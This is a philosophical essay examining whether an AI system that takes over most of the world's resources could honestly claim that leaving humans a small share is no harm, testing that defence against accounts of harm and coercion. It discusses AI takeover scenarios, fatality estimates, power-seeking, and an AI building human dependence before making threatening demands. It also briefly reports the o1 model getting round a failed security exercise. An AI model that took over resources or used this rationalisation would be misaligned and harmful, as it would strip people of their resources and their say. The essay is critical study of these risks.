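# When an AI system says humans gain from any share because it would otherwise have taken everything

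## What does the argument say, and when would an AI system need it?

An AI system, or a group of them, may one day control most of the resources that people live on: land, energy, computing hardware and the factories that make it. Suppose it keeps nearly all of this for its own purposes and leaves humans a small part. Someone defending the system could argue that it hasn't harmed humans, because it would otherwise have taken everything, so whatever they still have is a gain.

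The defence relies on an ordinary way of thinking about harm. To judge whether an act made a person worse off, we compare their situation with another, which philosophers call the baseline. Using the person's situation before the act as the baseline often gives the wrong answer. A surgeon who amputates an infected leg leaves her patient with less than he had that morning, but if the infection would have killed him by the weekend, hardly anyone would say that she harmed him. That judgement seems to depend on a counterfactual (a claim about what would have happened if something had been different), namely that he would have died without the operation. The AI system's defender wants to reason in the same way. But unlike the surgeon, who did not cause the infection, the AI system would itself have taken everything.

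### The premises

Call whoever decides how to divide the resources the allocator. Here that usually means an AI system, or several acting together. The argument then runs:

1. The allocator leaves humans some share of the resources.
2. Otherwise, humans would have had nothing.
3. An act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. So the allocator does not harm humans.

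The conclusion follows from the premises, given the small assumption that having the share is at least as good for humans as having nothing. (That could fail. A life in miserable captivity is a share of a sort.)

Premise 3 is one half of an existing philosophical account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states this account as the view that an event is harmful overall for someone if and only if it makes things go worse for them than they otherwise would have gone. Adam Wingårdh argues against accounts of this kind in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), but still describes them as dominant.

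The conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because harming someone means making their life go worse, while wronging them means violating what one owes them. A man who takes his neighbour's car for the night without asking, and returns it clean with a full tank before she notices, has wronged her but probably has not harmed her. An applicant who beats a rival to a job leaves the rival worse off without wronging them. So one could accept all four lines above and still think that the AI system wronged humans, for instance by taking what belonged to them. To show that humans have no complaint, the defender needs a further premise, that people may complain only of harm, and the car example is a reason to doubt it.

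### Could have, would have, or someone else would have

Most of the difficulty sits in the word "otherwise". Three quite different claims could stand behind it:

- The allocator *could* have taken everything.
- The allocator *would* have taken everything.
- *Other AI systems* would have taken everything.

The claim that a sufficiently powerful system could have taken everything is the easiest to establish, but it gives the argument almost no support. If a burglar steals a television and could have taken the piano too, the household has not gained a piano. Premise 3 is about what would have happened, and the system's ability to take everything doesn't show that it would have done so.

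So the argument requires a claim about what the system would have done. Its defender has to show that if the system had not made this particular division, it would have taken everything, rather than taking less or leaving humans alone. It is not enough to show that humans would have had no share if the system had left them none, which is trivially true. If the defender's claim is true, it is true because of the system's own choices or dispositions, which makes it a self-made counterfactual, one that holds because of the agent who cites it.

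The claim about other systems puts the danger outside the allocator, which makes the case look more like surgery. The claim has some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, warns that systems that do not prioritize power are likely to lose influence to those that do.

### One outcome, three baselines

Some numbers make it easier to see what the argument is for. Say that humans hold 100 units of resources before the AI system acts. The system then expands industry until the total is 10,000 units, and it leaves humans 30. Say also, purely for illustration, that a fair division of the enlarged total would give humans 1,000. (People will disagree about the right figure. All that matters is that it is well above 100.)

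| Baseline | What humans have in it | If the system leaves 30 | If the system leaves 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total seizure | 0 | gain of 30 | gain of 200 |
| What humans held before | 100 | loss of 70 | gain of 100 |
| Fair division of the new total | 1,000 | shortfall of 970 | shortfall of 800 |

With 30 units left, humans have lost 70 percent of what they had. The system can call this a gain only if the baseline is the system taking everything, so it needs the argument here.

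If humans are left with 200 units, the AI system mostly doesn't need the argument. Humans have twice what they started with, and the system's defender can say so without mentioning seizure. Humans can still complain that they should have more than 2 percent of a total that the system built partly out of their resources. This complaint is about fairness, and it is the only one to which "you would otherwise have had nothing" is still a relevant reply.

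Humans can, however, have more than before and still have less than if the AI system had never existed. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes this point. It predicts that humans will probably survive the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and live well, but with a tiny fraction of what they might have had. The reachable universe contains about 4 billion galaxies, and humans who delayed building such systems might eventually claim a good part of them, even if they started a thousand years later. Anyone who thinks that humans alone would have ended up with well over 200 units can still call 200 a loss.

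### Minds that might use the resources better

An allocator might also have a moral reason to keep most of the resources, separate from its power to take them. A digital mind, as the term is used here, is an AI system with experiences or interests that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that some digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, meaning they would be superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list nine ways this could happen. For example, software can be copied quickly, and a digital mind on fast hardware could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It could also do without housing and food, and its designers could free it from the boredom and tolerance that wear down human pleasures. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for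 a year, there is a strong case for giving it to the digital minds in a shortage.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the list mixes two kinds of case. The first involves numbers: fast copying makes digital minds numerous, and a large population can have a large combined claim even if no single member gets more out of a unit of energy than a human does. The second, which is more speculative, involves a being with an enormous individual capacity for well-being.

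Experts doubt that beings of the more speculative kind will matter soon. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, defining digital minds a little more narrowly, as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50 percent chance that someone will have created one by 2050. Respondents also estimated how much of all digital welfare would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, ten years after the first digital mind. The median estimate was 7.5 percent, the mean was 23.1 percent, and the most common answer was zero. The sample probably leans towards people who already take digital minds seriously, so a wider group might well have been more doubtful.

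Suppose that super-beneficiaries do arrive. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) 100 percent of resources go to humans.
- (B) 100 percent go to super-beneficiaries.
- (C) 99.99 percent go to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans.

Shulman and Bostrom favour C. To a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B. To an ordinary human, C may be more than 90 percent as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich that a ten-thousandth of it would be plenty. It therefore seems wise, before anyone knows which side will prevail, to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. They say this would hedge against moral error and respect moral disagreement, and they also mention game-theoretic considerations and realpolitik.

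Although their last two reasons relate to power, they never defend C by saying that super-beneficiaries would otherwise have seized everything. Instead, they compare what humans get under C with what humans get under A, the best outcome humans could hope for, and find it nearly as good. An allocator that could show this would not need zero as a baseline. They are also wary of letting bargaining power set the shares, which they think comes close to "might makes right".

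The case for C depends on growth. In the example above, 0.01 percent of 10,000 units is one unit, a hundredth of what humans started with. Humans get back to 100 units only when the total reaches a million. This is no objection to Shulman and Bostrom, who have in mind an increase of many orders of magnitude. But an allocator that quoted their percentages in a world without that growth would again need the argument from seizure.

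### What it would cost to keep humans alive

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that sparing humans would mainly delay an AI system's expansion across space, probably by less than a month, while it worked around the humans on Earth. The system would lose well under one billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping humans only as uploads, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take closer to one trillionth.

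People who expect the worst accept figures of about this size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of attempts to build superintelligence, considers a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy the system collects by 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault could easily afford but would not give. The website for Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares makes the same point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* It calculates that 8 billion people, at 100 watts each, run on 800 gigawatts, and argues that a system that harvests stars would still need some reason to use that power to support people.

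So the two camps roughly agree on how much an AI system would give up by sparing humans, but disagree about whether any system would choose to give it up. Redwood Research thinks a system would probably have some small motive, with a likelihood of perhaps 85 percent, either because it cares slightly about humans or because someone else compensates it for sparing them. That motive might not be enough, and humans might die in the takeover itself. Redwood's overall guess is that if AI systems seize power, about half of the people then living die, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. One reader replied that the chance of AI systems caring "even a little bit" was no more than 10 to 15 percent. These figures are guesses and are labelled as such in the notes.

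Because a larger share for humans would use few of its resources, an allocator that leaves them 30 units can't easily argue that more would have been too much to give up. Survival alone is not much of a share either, since a system with only a faint interest in humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Material comfort also doesn't include influence. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes losing the capacity to build a good daily life from losing any say in how civilisation develops, and humans could keep that capacity while having no say at all.

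### Whether it would have taken everything

Yudkowsky thinks an AI system would take everything. He argues that an AI that settled in the woods with one solar panel would be a commercial failure, and its makers would replace it with a more driven one. Training systems on harder and harder problems also makes them more tenacious. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 model was given a security exercise that had failed to start, and it found a way to start the exercise and make it print the answer. And if a system ends up with a hundred different wants, at least one of them is probably a want that a little more energy would always help satisfy.

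Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that arguments like this wrongly infer what an agent would do from what would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, one has to show that they would want that much power despite the harm to everyone else, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking show this. Some of his evidence is weak, such as his report that a chatbot, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, declined to give everyone tumours for research. That is little evidence of how a far more capable system would act on its own. But his main point is about the burden of proof, and it applies directly to an allocator that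 says "I would have taken everything". Even if the allocator could have taken everything and had a use for it, that does not show that it would have. Bales, who examines what would follow if AI systems did acquire great power, also guesses that they will not seek it insatiably.

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gets to a similar place while granting the pessimists nearly everything. In one of his models the system cares nothing for humans, has no rivals, and faces no possible punishment. It can steal all that humans produce now, after which they produce less, or it can tax them at a rate that keeps them working. Write S for what it gets by stealing everything once, s for the smaller amount it gets in each later period, T for the tax it collects every period, and δ for how much it values a unit next period relative to a unit today (between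 0 and 1). It prefers to tax whenever

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose that humans produce 100 units per period, and that the system can either take 70 every period indefinitely or seize all 100 once and get only 10 per period afterward. It will choose to tax as long as its discount factor δ is at least 30/90, or one third. A machine that expects to last for centuries would presumably be more patient than that. Such a system leaves humans 30 units per period, and it is false that it would otherwise have taken everything, because doing so would have left it worse off.

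The model works only if human labour is worth more to the system than the resources humans use up, and Yudkowsky denies that it would be. Trade theory shows that a weak producer can gain from trading with a strong one, but it assumes that the weak producer survives. Once cars arrived, horses' work was not always worth the hay they ate. Thompson answers that a superintelligence would have better uses for its attention than mundane production. That may hold for a while, but it is hard to see why such a system would not build cheaper machines to do that work. If it did, the tax base would be worth nothing to it.

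The allocator's reason for leaving humans a share is also evidence about whether it would otherwise have left nothing. If it left 30 units because it cares about humans a little, or because a working population produces more for it than a ruined one, then that reason was there all along and total seizure was never the likely alternative. Leaving a share is most consistent with the claim that it would otherwise have taken everything when the reason came from outside. Redwood Research mentions the possibility that an AI system with no concern for humans keeps them alive because another party, perhaps an alien civilisation that it meets, pays it to. Without the payment it would have taken everything, so humans are better off than they would have been, though the credit belongs to whoever paid.

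## Does someone do harm if they would otherwise have done worse?

Premise 3 of the argument, that an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, comes from the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Hanna states the account in terms of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way that things could have gone. Write W(e) for how well a person's life goes given that some event e happens, and W(not-e) for how well it goes in the closest world where e doesn't happen, meaning the one that differs least from what actually happened. Then e harms that person overall if and only if

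W(not-e) > W(e).

If the inequality is reversed, e benefits them. The word "overall" matters because an event can be bad for someone in one respect but good on balance. A surgeon's cut is a pro tanto harm (a harm in some respect) because it hurts, but an operation that saves the patient's life is not an overall harm.

Philosophers have good reasons to like this account. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, argues against it but grants that it is simple and elegant and can explain why death is usually bad for the person who dies. Someone who dies painlessly in an accident loses the good years that would have followed. The account also separates an act's effect from everything else that is happening, so it doesn't count an infection as harm done by the surgeon who amputates the infected leg.

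The allocator leaves humans 30 of the 100 units they held. If resources stand in for well-being and the allocator would otherwise have taken everything, then W(e) is 30 and W(not-e) is 0. The account implies that the allocator did humans no harm and even benefited them.

### The coach and the philosopher

The best-known objection comes from Norcross's *Harming In Context* (2005). Bobby Knight, a basketball coach famous for his temper, flies into a rage at a philosopher, whom later writers call Phil, and chokes him. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* quotes the original version, in which the choking partly crushes the victim's windpipe and permanently damages his voice box. But Knight has been going to anger-management classes, and he chokes Phil as a result of applying what he learned there. Without the classes, he would have torn Phil's arms off.

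In the closest world where Knight doesn't choke Phil, Knight dismembers him. So the account implies that Knight benefited Phil by choking him, which hardly anyone can believe. Philosophers call this the preemption problem, because one bad event prevents another that would have been worse. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg describe a similar case, in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. They also state what Knight's story leaves implicit, that the attacker could have left his victim alone. The allocator's case has this structure too, since the same agent does the damage and would otherwise have done the greater damage that makes it look like a gain.

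Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, describes a further oddity from Norcross. The more malevolent someone is, the more of their cruel acts the account counts as benefits, because they would usually have done something worse instead. Likewise, the kinder someone is, the more of their kind acts it counts as harms, because they would usually have done something better. Suppose one allocator leaves humans 200 units and would otherwise have left 210, while another leaves 30 and would otherwise have left none. The account implies that the first harmed humans and the second benefited them, although any human would rather live under the first. Carlson uses cases like this to argue that the account cannot be right if harm is something we have reason to avoid.

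Hanna accepts that Knight's case refutes the simple account, but only if Knight is in control of himself. If choking Phil is the only way Knight can stop himself from dismembering him, the choking is a benefit. Hanna compares this to someone who is turning into the Hulk and, before the change is complete, locks another person in a basement to keep them safe, hurting them slightly in the process. An allocator using this excuse would have to show that it couldn't have left humans alone, which is a much stronger claim than that it wouldn't have.

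### Describing the act differently

Hanna keeps the simple test for mere events, such as falling rocks, but changes it for free acts. He compares Knight's act with the closest world in which Knight performs no free act of the same type. The type depends on Knight's fundamental intention, the one needed to explain both what he did and what he would otherwise have done. That is his intention to hurt Phil, which explains both why he choked Phil and why he would otherwise have torn Phil's arms off. Knight also intended to restrain himself, but that intention can't explain why he would otherwise have torn Phil's arms off. Without the intention to hurt Phil, Knight would have left him in peace, so the choking was harmful.

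The allocator also fails this test. If it wants resources for its own projects, that aim explains both why it took 70 of the humans' units and why it would otherwise have taken all 100. Without the aim, it would presumably have left humans what they had. Calling the division generous doesn't help, for the same reason that Knight can't call the choking an act of restraint.

An agent with a different aim might have done something worse still. Immerman imagines that Knight has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people. If this Knight had not wanted to hurt Phil, he would have tried to improve him with the bat, which would have injured him more. Hanna's test then implies once again that the choking was harmless. Perhaps an AI system, too, would have taken charge of all human resources for humans' own good, and managed them disastrously, if it had not been pursuing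 its own projects. Its actual seizure of 70 units would then count as harmless, which seems wrong.

Fred Feldman's approach, as Immerman applies it to Knight, is to ask which states of affairs are harmful. The fact that Knight *choked* Phil is not harmful, because Phil would otherwise have been dismembered, but the fact that Knight *attacked* Phil is harmful, because without an attack Phil would have been fine. I think this fits the allocator rather well, at least as a diagnosis. Humans can't complain that the allocator left them 30 units rather than none, but they can complain that it took their resources.

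Immerman objects that choking someone until his windpipe is partly crushed is surely a harmful act, and Feldman has to deny this. The view can be restated to cover acts, but only by treating the choking and the attack as two separate acts, which is controversial. The allocator's defender could also choose a favorable description. "It left humans a share" and "it took most of what humans had" can both be true of the same decision, but only the second makes it look harmful.

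Neil Feit asks instead whether several events are harmful *together*. This helps when two people shoot a man at the same instant and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot makes him worse off than he would have been without it, but the two together do. The idea may be useful when several AI systems could each have taken everything. But Hanna reports that on Feit's account the choking still counts as beneficial overall, presumably because Knight's worse attack never happened and so can't be grouped with it. Likewise, a total seizure that never happened can't be grouped with a partial one.

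### Letting the conversation choose the comparison

Norcross replaced the closest world with the *appropriate* alternative. On his view, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than that alternative would have, and which alternative is appropriate depends partly on the conversation. In an example of his that Eggleston retells, Norcross's father writes a will leaving him half the estate. Norcross would have inherited all of it without a will, but he has been a poor son and deserves none. "The will harmed him" can be true in a conversation about how he had planned to invest the whole estate, and "the will benefited him" can be true in a conversation about what he deserved.

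If that is right, whoever describes the allocator's choice has some influence over whether it counts as harmful. A defender who starts by describing total seizure invites people to compare the outcome with humans getting nothing. But Immerman, criticising a similar view held by Justin Klocksiem, argues that mentioning the worse alternative isn't enough to change our judgement. Anyone who tells Knight's story has to mention the dismemberment, and the choking still seems harmful.

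Eggleston and Norcross argued over this view in the journal *Utilitas* in 2025. Eggleston objected that it would let someone say, "Yesterday I called that act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." This sounds false. Competent speakers know that words like "I" and "here" change their reference from one conversation to the next, but they don't think "harm" does. It is also strange that someone who knew everything about an act and its effects might still need to study the conversation in which it was called a harm to tell whether that claim was true.

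Norcross replied in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that people have made this kind of mistake before. Many once thought that standards of politeness and sacrilege were universal, but it is now widely accepted that they vary. He also thinks that disagreements would be rare in practice, because our moral concerns help determine what we compare an act with. If he poked Eggleston in the eye with a sharp stick, almost any conversation about it would compare the poke with leaving the eye alone.

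This account probably gives the verdict most people want about the allocator, since leaving humans alone, or leaving them more, is an obvious alternative. But it depends on a judgement about what the allocator ought to have done. Someone who thinks the allocator was entitled to the resources would choose a different comparison, and the account gives no independent way to show that they are wrong.

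### Comparing with the past

A simpler approach ignores what would otherwise have happened and looks at what people had before. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) defends the view that an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. On this view, Knight harmed Phil by crushing his working windpipe, and the allocator harmed humans by cutting their 100 units to 30. We don't need to work out what Knight or the allocator would otherwise have done, which is a large advantage when the only one who can tell us is the agent who benefits from the answer.

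Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, also prefers a historical test, and discusses a case from Joel Feinberg that helps show why. A taxi driver carelessly crashes on the way to the airport. The passenger breaks his leg and misses his flight, which then crashes, killing everyone on board. The passenger is far better off than he would have been without the taxi crash, but it still seems natural to say that the driver harmed him by breaking his leg.

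Comparing someone's situation with her past is sometimes a poor way to judge harm. Immerman describes pushing a pedestrian out of the path of a car, so that she falls and skins her knee. The push left her worse off than she was a moment earlier, but it also saved her life. Zhou's account can handle this case because it concerns pro tanto harm, or harm in one respect, and the skinned knee is a harm of that kind whether or not the push was harmful overall. But the allocator's defender can likewise concede that losing 70 units was a harm in one respect and claim that avoiding total seizure outweighed it. That claim brings back the counterfactual that the historical test was meant to avoid.

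The test can also miss harms. In a case from Johansson and Risberg, a boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother, who doesn't want him to get well, gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than before, but she has plainly harmed him. Similarly, if humans held 100 units and were on course for 1,000, an AI system could freeze them at 100 without making anyone worse off than before. People born after the allocator divided the resources have never had more than a small part of the 30 units, so comparing their situation with their own past shows no loss.

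Johansson and Risberg propose that harming someone just means adversely affecting their well-being. They don't analyze "adversely affecting" any further, and they admit that this may make their account less illuminating than its rivals. Their account fits the natural verdict on Knight and on the drugged boy. I doubt it would settle the argument about the allocator, because anyone who thinks the allocator did no harm will also deny that it affected humans adversely.

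### Comparing with doing nothing

When Knight points out that he would have done something worse if he hadn't choked Phil, Phil can reply that he would have been better off if Knight had left him alone. Immerman bases an account of harm on this reply, on which you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. Choking Phil is worse for him than doing nothing, so it harms him, whatever else Knight might have done.

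In a later paper, *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman explains why this choice of baseline is principled. A baseline should hold outside factors constant, such as the infection in the surgeon's case, and replace the act with something neutral. Dismemberment is not neutral, so an act can be better than dismemberment and still be terrible. Immerman concludes that the neutral option is to leave the other party alone, rather than to do what morality requires and no more. If a dog is about to attack a toddler and the toddler's parent injures the dog with a rock, the parent has done what morality requires but has still harmed the dog.

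This seems to me the best answer to the allocator's argument in its basic form. If the system had done nothing to humans, they would have kept their 100 units. It left them 30, so it harmed them. The claim that it would otherwise have taken everything is irrelevant, because taking everything would also have been doing something to them.

But in some situations doing nothing is the worst option for the victim. Eggleston defends two versions of the counterfactual account. One compares the act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and the other with what would have happened if the agent had been absent. He tests them on a case of Norcross's. A scientist has set up a machine that will put a victim in agony unless somebody presses one of 100 buttons. Button 99 makes the agony very slightly milder, each lower button makes it a little milder still, and button 0 prevents it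 completely. The scientist hands the controls to a visitor, who presses 99. Norcross thinks the visitor clearly harmed the victim. Eggleston says that only a monster would choose 99, but that strictly speaking the visitor benefited the victim, who would otherwise have suffered slightly more.

### When humans already depend on the system

An allocator could put itself in the visitor's position by taking over the farms, the water supply and the power grid, and running them until humans no longer had the tools or skills to do so. Suppose it then delivered 30 units a year. If it did nothing for humans this year, people would starve, so by the doing-nothing test each delivery is a benefit, however much the system keeps back. The baseline is again zero, but here the defender doesn't have to claim that the system would have chosen to take everything.

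Immerman's rule about timing makes this hard to avoid, because "doing nothing" means doing nothing during the period of the act. He gives the example of someone who poisons your drink, changes their mind, and knocks the glass out of your hand, injuring you slightly. Knocking the glass away benefits you, even though the same person created the danger. By the same reasoning, each year's delivery benefits humans by rescuing them from a dependence that the system created.

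The natural response is to look at a longer period. Immerman does something similar with a story in which Batman gives Robin some golf clubs and then takes them back. Taking them back harms Robin, but the two acts together leave him no worse off than if Batman had done nothing. The allocator's case is the reverse, because each delivery benefits humans but the takeover and the deliveries together harm them. If the system had done nothing from the beginning, humans would still have their 100 units. That seems right to me, although Immerman leaves open whether every act in a harmful series is itself harmful.

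A longer period doesn't always help. Suppose that humans, who had 100 units a year, willingly handed their farms to an AI system that farmed better. For fifty years it supplied 150 units a year, and they forgot how to farm. It then cut the supply to 30 units a year, where it has stayed for ten years. If we start counting at the cut, humans would have starved if the AI had then done nothing, so supplying 30 was a benefit. If we start from the beginning, humans have received an average of (50 × 150 + 10 × 30) / 60 = 130 units a year, which is more than 100. The cut doesn't count as a harm in either case, although the people living through it would surely complain about it first.

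The verdict may even depend on how the deliveries work. If they run automatically until the system reduces them, doing nothing leaves humans with 150 units, and the cut harms them. If the system has to order each delivery, doing nothing leaves them with none. It is hard to believe that this detail matters so much.

Comparing what the system did with its absence, instead of its inactivity, can give a different result. Norcross adds a bystander to the button case, who would have pressed 0 but left on seeing that the visitor had the controls. Pressing 99 was a benefit compared with the visitor staying and doing nothing, which would have left the victim slightly worse off, but it was a harm compared with the visitor never coming, since the victim would then have felt no pain. Norcross infers that at most one of Eggleston's two versions can be correct. For humans who depend on the allocator, comparing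 with absence seems fairer, since without the system they would have kept their own farms. But it requires guessing how decades of history would have gone, and in the example above it still implies no harm unless humans farming on their own would have averaged more than 130 units a year.

Immerman thinks such cases can be very wrong without being harmful. He considers a man who adopts a dog and then neglects it. The neglect leaves the dog no worse off than if the man had done nothing to it, so it is a failure to benefit the dog, though a terrible one, partly because he had taken on an obligation to look after it. An AI system that took over the farms and then kept people short of food would be in much the same position.

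### If harmless acts can still be wrong

Defenders of the original account can similarly say that Knight wronged Phil horribly and that we mistake the wrong for a harm. Hanna warns that we tend to call acts harmful when we think they are wrong or badly motivated. A boulder that lands on someone does the same damage whether it fell or somebody pushed it. Hanna makes this point about other cases and doesn't use it to excuse Knight.

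This reply preserves the account of harm but does little to defend the allocator. If an act can be monstrous without harming anyone, the allocator's defender can still conclude that humans were not harmed, but can no longer assume that people have grounds for complaint only when they are harmed.

Norcross goes further and questions the point of the verdict. He argues that once we know what each of the 100 buttons does, and that 0 is as easy to press as 99, we know everything that matters about the visitor's choice, so learning that 99 was technically a benefit doesn't make the choice any better. He concludes that harm has no fundamental role in morality, though he thinks ordinary talk of harm is useful. Ben Bradley makes a more drastic proposal, quoted by Johansson and Risberg, that harm should "go the way of phlogiston", a supposed substance that chemists once used to explain burning and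 later abandoned.

Without the concept of harm, the allocator's defender could no longer say that it did no harm. Humans would also lose their simplest complaint, that it harmed them. They would have to say instead what they were owed, or point out that the allocator could have left them 100 units, or 1,000, and chose to leave 30. I don't think they would lose much, because these complaints don't depend on what the allocator would otherwise have done. Its defender can't answer them by saying that it would have taken everything.

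### Would it really have left nothing?

So far we have accepted the allocator's claim that it would otherwise have taken everything. We know what would have happened in Knight's case because Norcross made up the story. We can't stipulate what a real AI system would have done, and if it hadn't made the choice it did, it might have done almost the same thing.

Carlson gives an example with darts. You win $1,000 for hitting a certain board and $1,200 for hitting a thin ring around it, which you aren't skilled enough to hit on purpose. You hit the board. Carlson argues that in the nearest possible worlds where you miss the board, you throw in almost the same direction at almost the same speed, so it is reasonable to suppose that you would have hit the ring. The counterfactual account then implies, absurdly, that hitting the board harmed you.

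An allocator that cared enough about humans to leave them 30 units is in a similar position. It might well have left 29 or 31 otherwise. The account implies that it harmed humans by one unit if it would otherwise have left 31, and benefited them by one unit if it would otherwise have left 29. If it might have done either, Carlson's comments on a variant of the darts case suggest that it neither harmed nor benefited them. Humans did not gain 30 units in any of these cases.

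The defender can reply that the relevant act was leaving humans *something*, not leaving them exactly 30. But that only brings back the trivial truth that humans would have had nothing if the system had left them nothing. We need to know what else the system would have decided. Carlson considers a version of the account that compares an intentional act with the alternative the agent would have chosen instead. He rejects it as a general account of harm, but the comparison is a sensible one to make here.

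The answer depends partly on why the allocator made its first choice. Hanna discusses a case of Klocksiem's in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. If Archie kept it out of selfishness, he probably wouldn't have given it to Jughead anyway. If he kept it because a snob made fun of it, he might well have given it to Jughead otherwise. Similarly, an allocator with a steady concern for humans would have chosen a similar share for them as its second choice. But if it had a settled plan to take everything and left the 30 units on a whim, humans would have had nothing without that whim.

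The system's choice might also have been all or nothing. Suppose the smallest self-sustaining human settlement needs 30 units, and the system sees no value in a larger one. A settlement can't sustain itself on 29 units, and the system has no interest in giving 31, so its second choice may well be to give nothing. If so, the counterfactual is true, and the system really is in Knight's position.

In practice we would probably have to rely on probabilities. Hanna notes that some philosophers doubt there are any facts about what a free agent would have done, but thinks there could still be facts about what it would *probably* have done. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the allocator would have taken everything, and a 90 percent chance that it would have left humans about 30 units anyway. Humans could then have expected 0.9 × 30 = 27 units otherwise, so their expected gain is 3. The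 gain would be 30 only if the allocator was otherwise certain to take everything.

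## Is leaving humans a share an offer or a threat?

The allocators considered so far never asked humans for anything in return. A real one might say that humans can keep 30 units if they stop resisting and accept its ownership of the rest, but that it will take everything if they refuse. "You would otherwise have nothing" then states one of the system's terms, whereas before it was a guess about what the system would have done.

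Most people would call this a threat, while the system's defender would rather call it an offer. In the encyclopedia article *Coercion*, Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Many philosophers think threats can coerce people but offers can't. The wording of a proposal doesn't show which it is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life". To tell a threat from an offer, we again have to choose a baseline for judging whether the person would be worse off.

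### The slave-owner and the drug supplier

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test that most later writers start from. A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been in the normal or expected course of events. People who refuse to give strangers their money don't normally get shot, so the robber is making a threat.

But "expected" can refer to what people predict or to what morality requires, and Nozick's best-known example separates the two. A slave-owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, sets out the outcomes in roughly this way:

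| | Under the proposal | Without it, as the slave would predict | If the owner did what he ought to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slave does the task | no beating | beating | no beating |
| The slave refuses | beating | beating | no beating |

If the slave refuses, he gets the beating he would have expected anyway, so the owner has made him an offer relative to what he expected. But refusing leaves him worse off than he would be if the owner treated him as morality requires, so by that baseline the owner has threatened him.

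In Nozick's other example, a supplier who usually sells an addict drugs for $20 says that today he will hand them over only if the addict beats someone up. If the addict refuses, he gets no drugs. That leaves him worse off than he would have expected, but no worse off than if the supplier did what morality requires, assuming the supplier shouldn't be giving him drugs at all.

When the two baselines give different answers, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would rather have what morality requires, and the addict would rather have his usual supply, so both proposals are threats. Suppose the police have arrested the usual supplier, and a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest makes the addict the same proposal. The addict had no reason to expect drugs from the stranger, so this proposal is an offer.

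Under Nozick's rule, an allocator can't turn a threat into an offer by seizing human property year after year. People might come to predict that they will lose the rest, but they would still be entitled to it. The rule gives less protection to things that people expect but have no right to. If the drug supplier first stopped selling for six months, the addict would neither expect the drugs nor have a right to them, and the same demand would then be an offer. An AI system could do the same by first withholding anything it had supplied as a favour.

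Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should count only when the baselines disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if preferences always decided whether a proposal was a threat, an employer would be coercing an idle worker by firing them, since the worker would prefer to be paid for doing nothing. Humans might likewise prefer to own several galaxies, but an allocator doesn't threaten them merely by proposing less.

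### When a seller raises the price

Harry Frankfurt objected that Nozick's test counts ordinary price rises as threats. If a baker doubles a price he has charged for years, a customer who refuses the new price gets no bread and is worse off than before. Yet the baker is surely just making a less attractive offer.

Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had not intervened at all. Without the baker there would be no bread, so more expensive bread is still an offer. If an AI system takes over a world in which humans hold 100 units, they would have kept all 100 without the system, so its demand is a threat. This test is close to the one Immerman uses for harm, which compares an act with doing nothing.

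Frankfurt's baseline can't explain why some proposals to withhold a benefit are threats. In Stevens's example, a parent will stop a child's pocket money if the child keeps misbehaving. Without the parent's intervention there would be no pocket money either, so the baseline doesn't show why this is a threat. Frankfurt therefore adds that withholding a benefit can be a threat if the recipient needs it, can't get it elsewhere, and faces an unfair or improper price for it. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Frankfurt, describes such a recipient as being in the proposer's power. A drug supplier meets all three conditions if he requires a dependent addict to beat someone up in exchange for drugs. A baker with competitors nearby does not, because customers can buy bread elsewhere.

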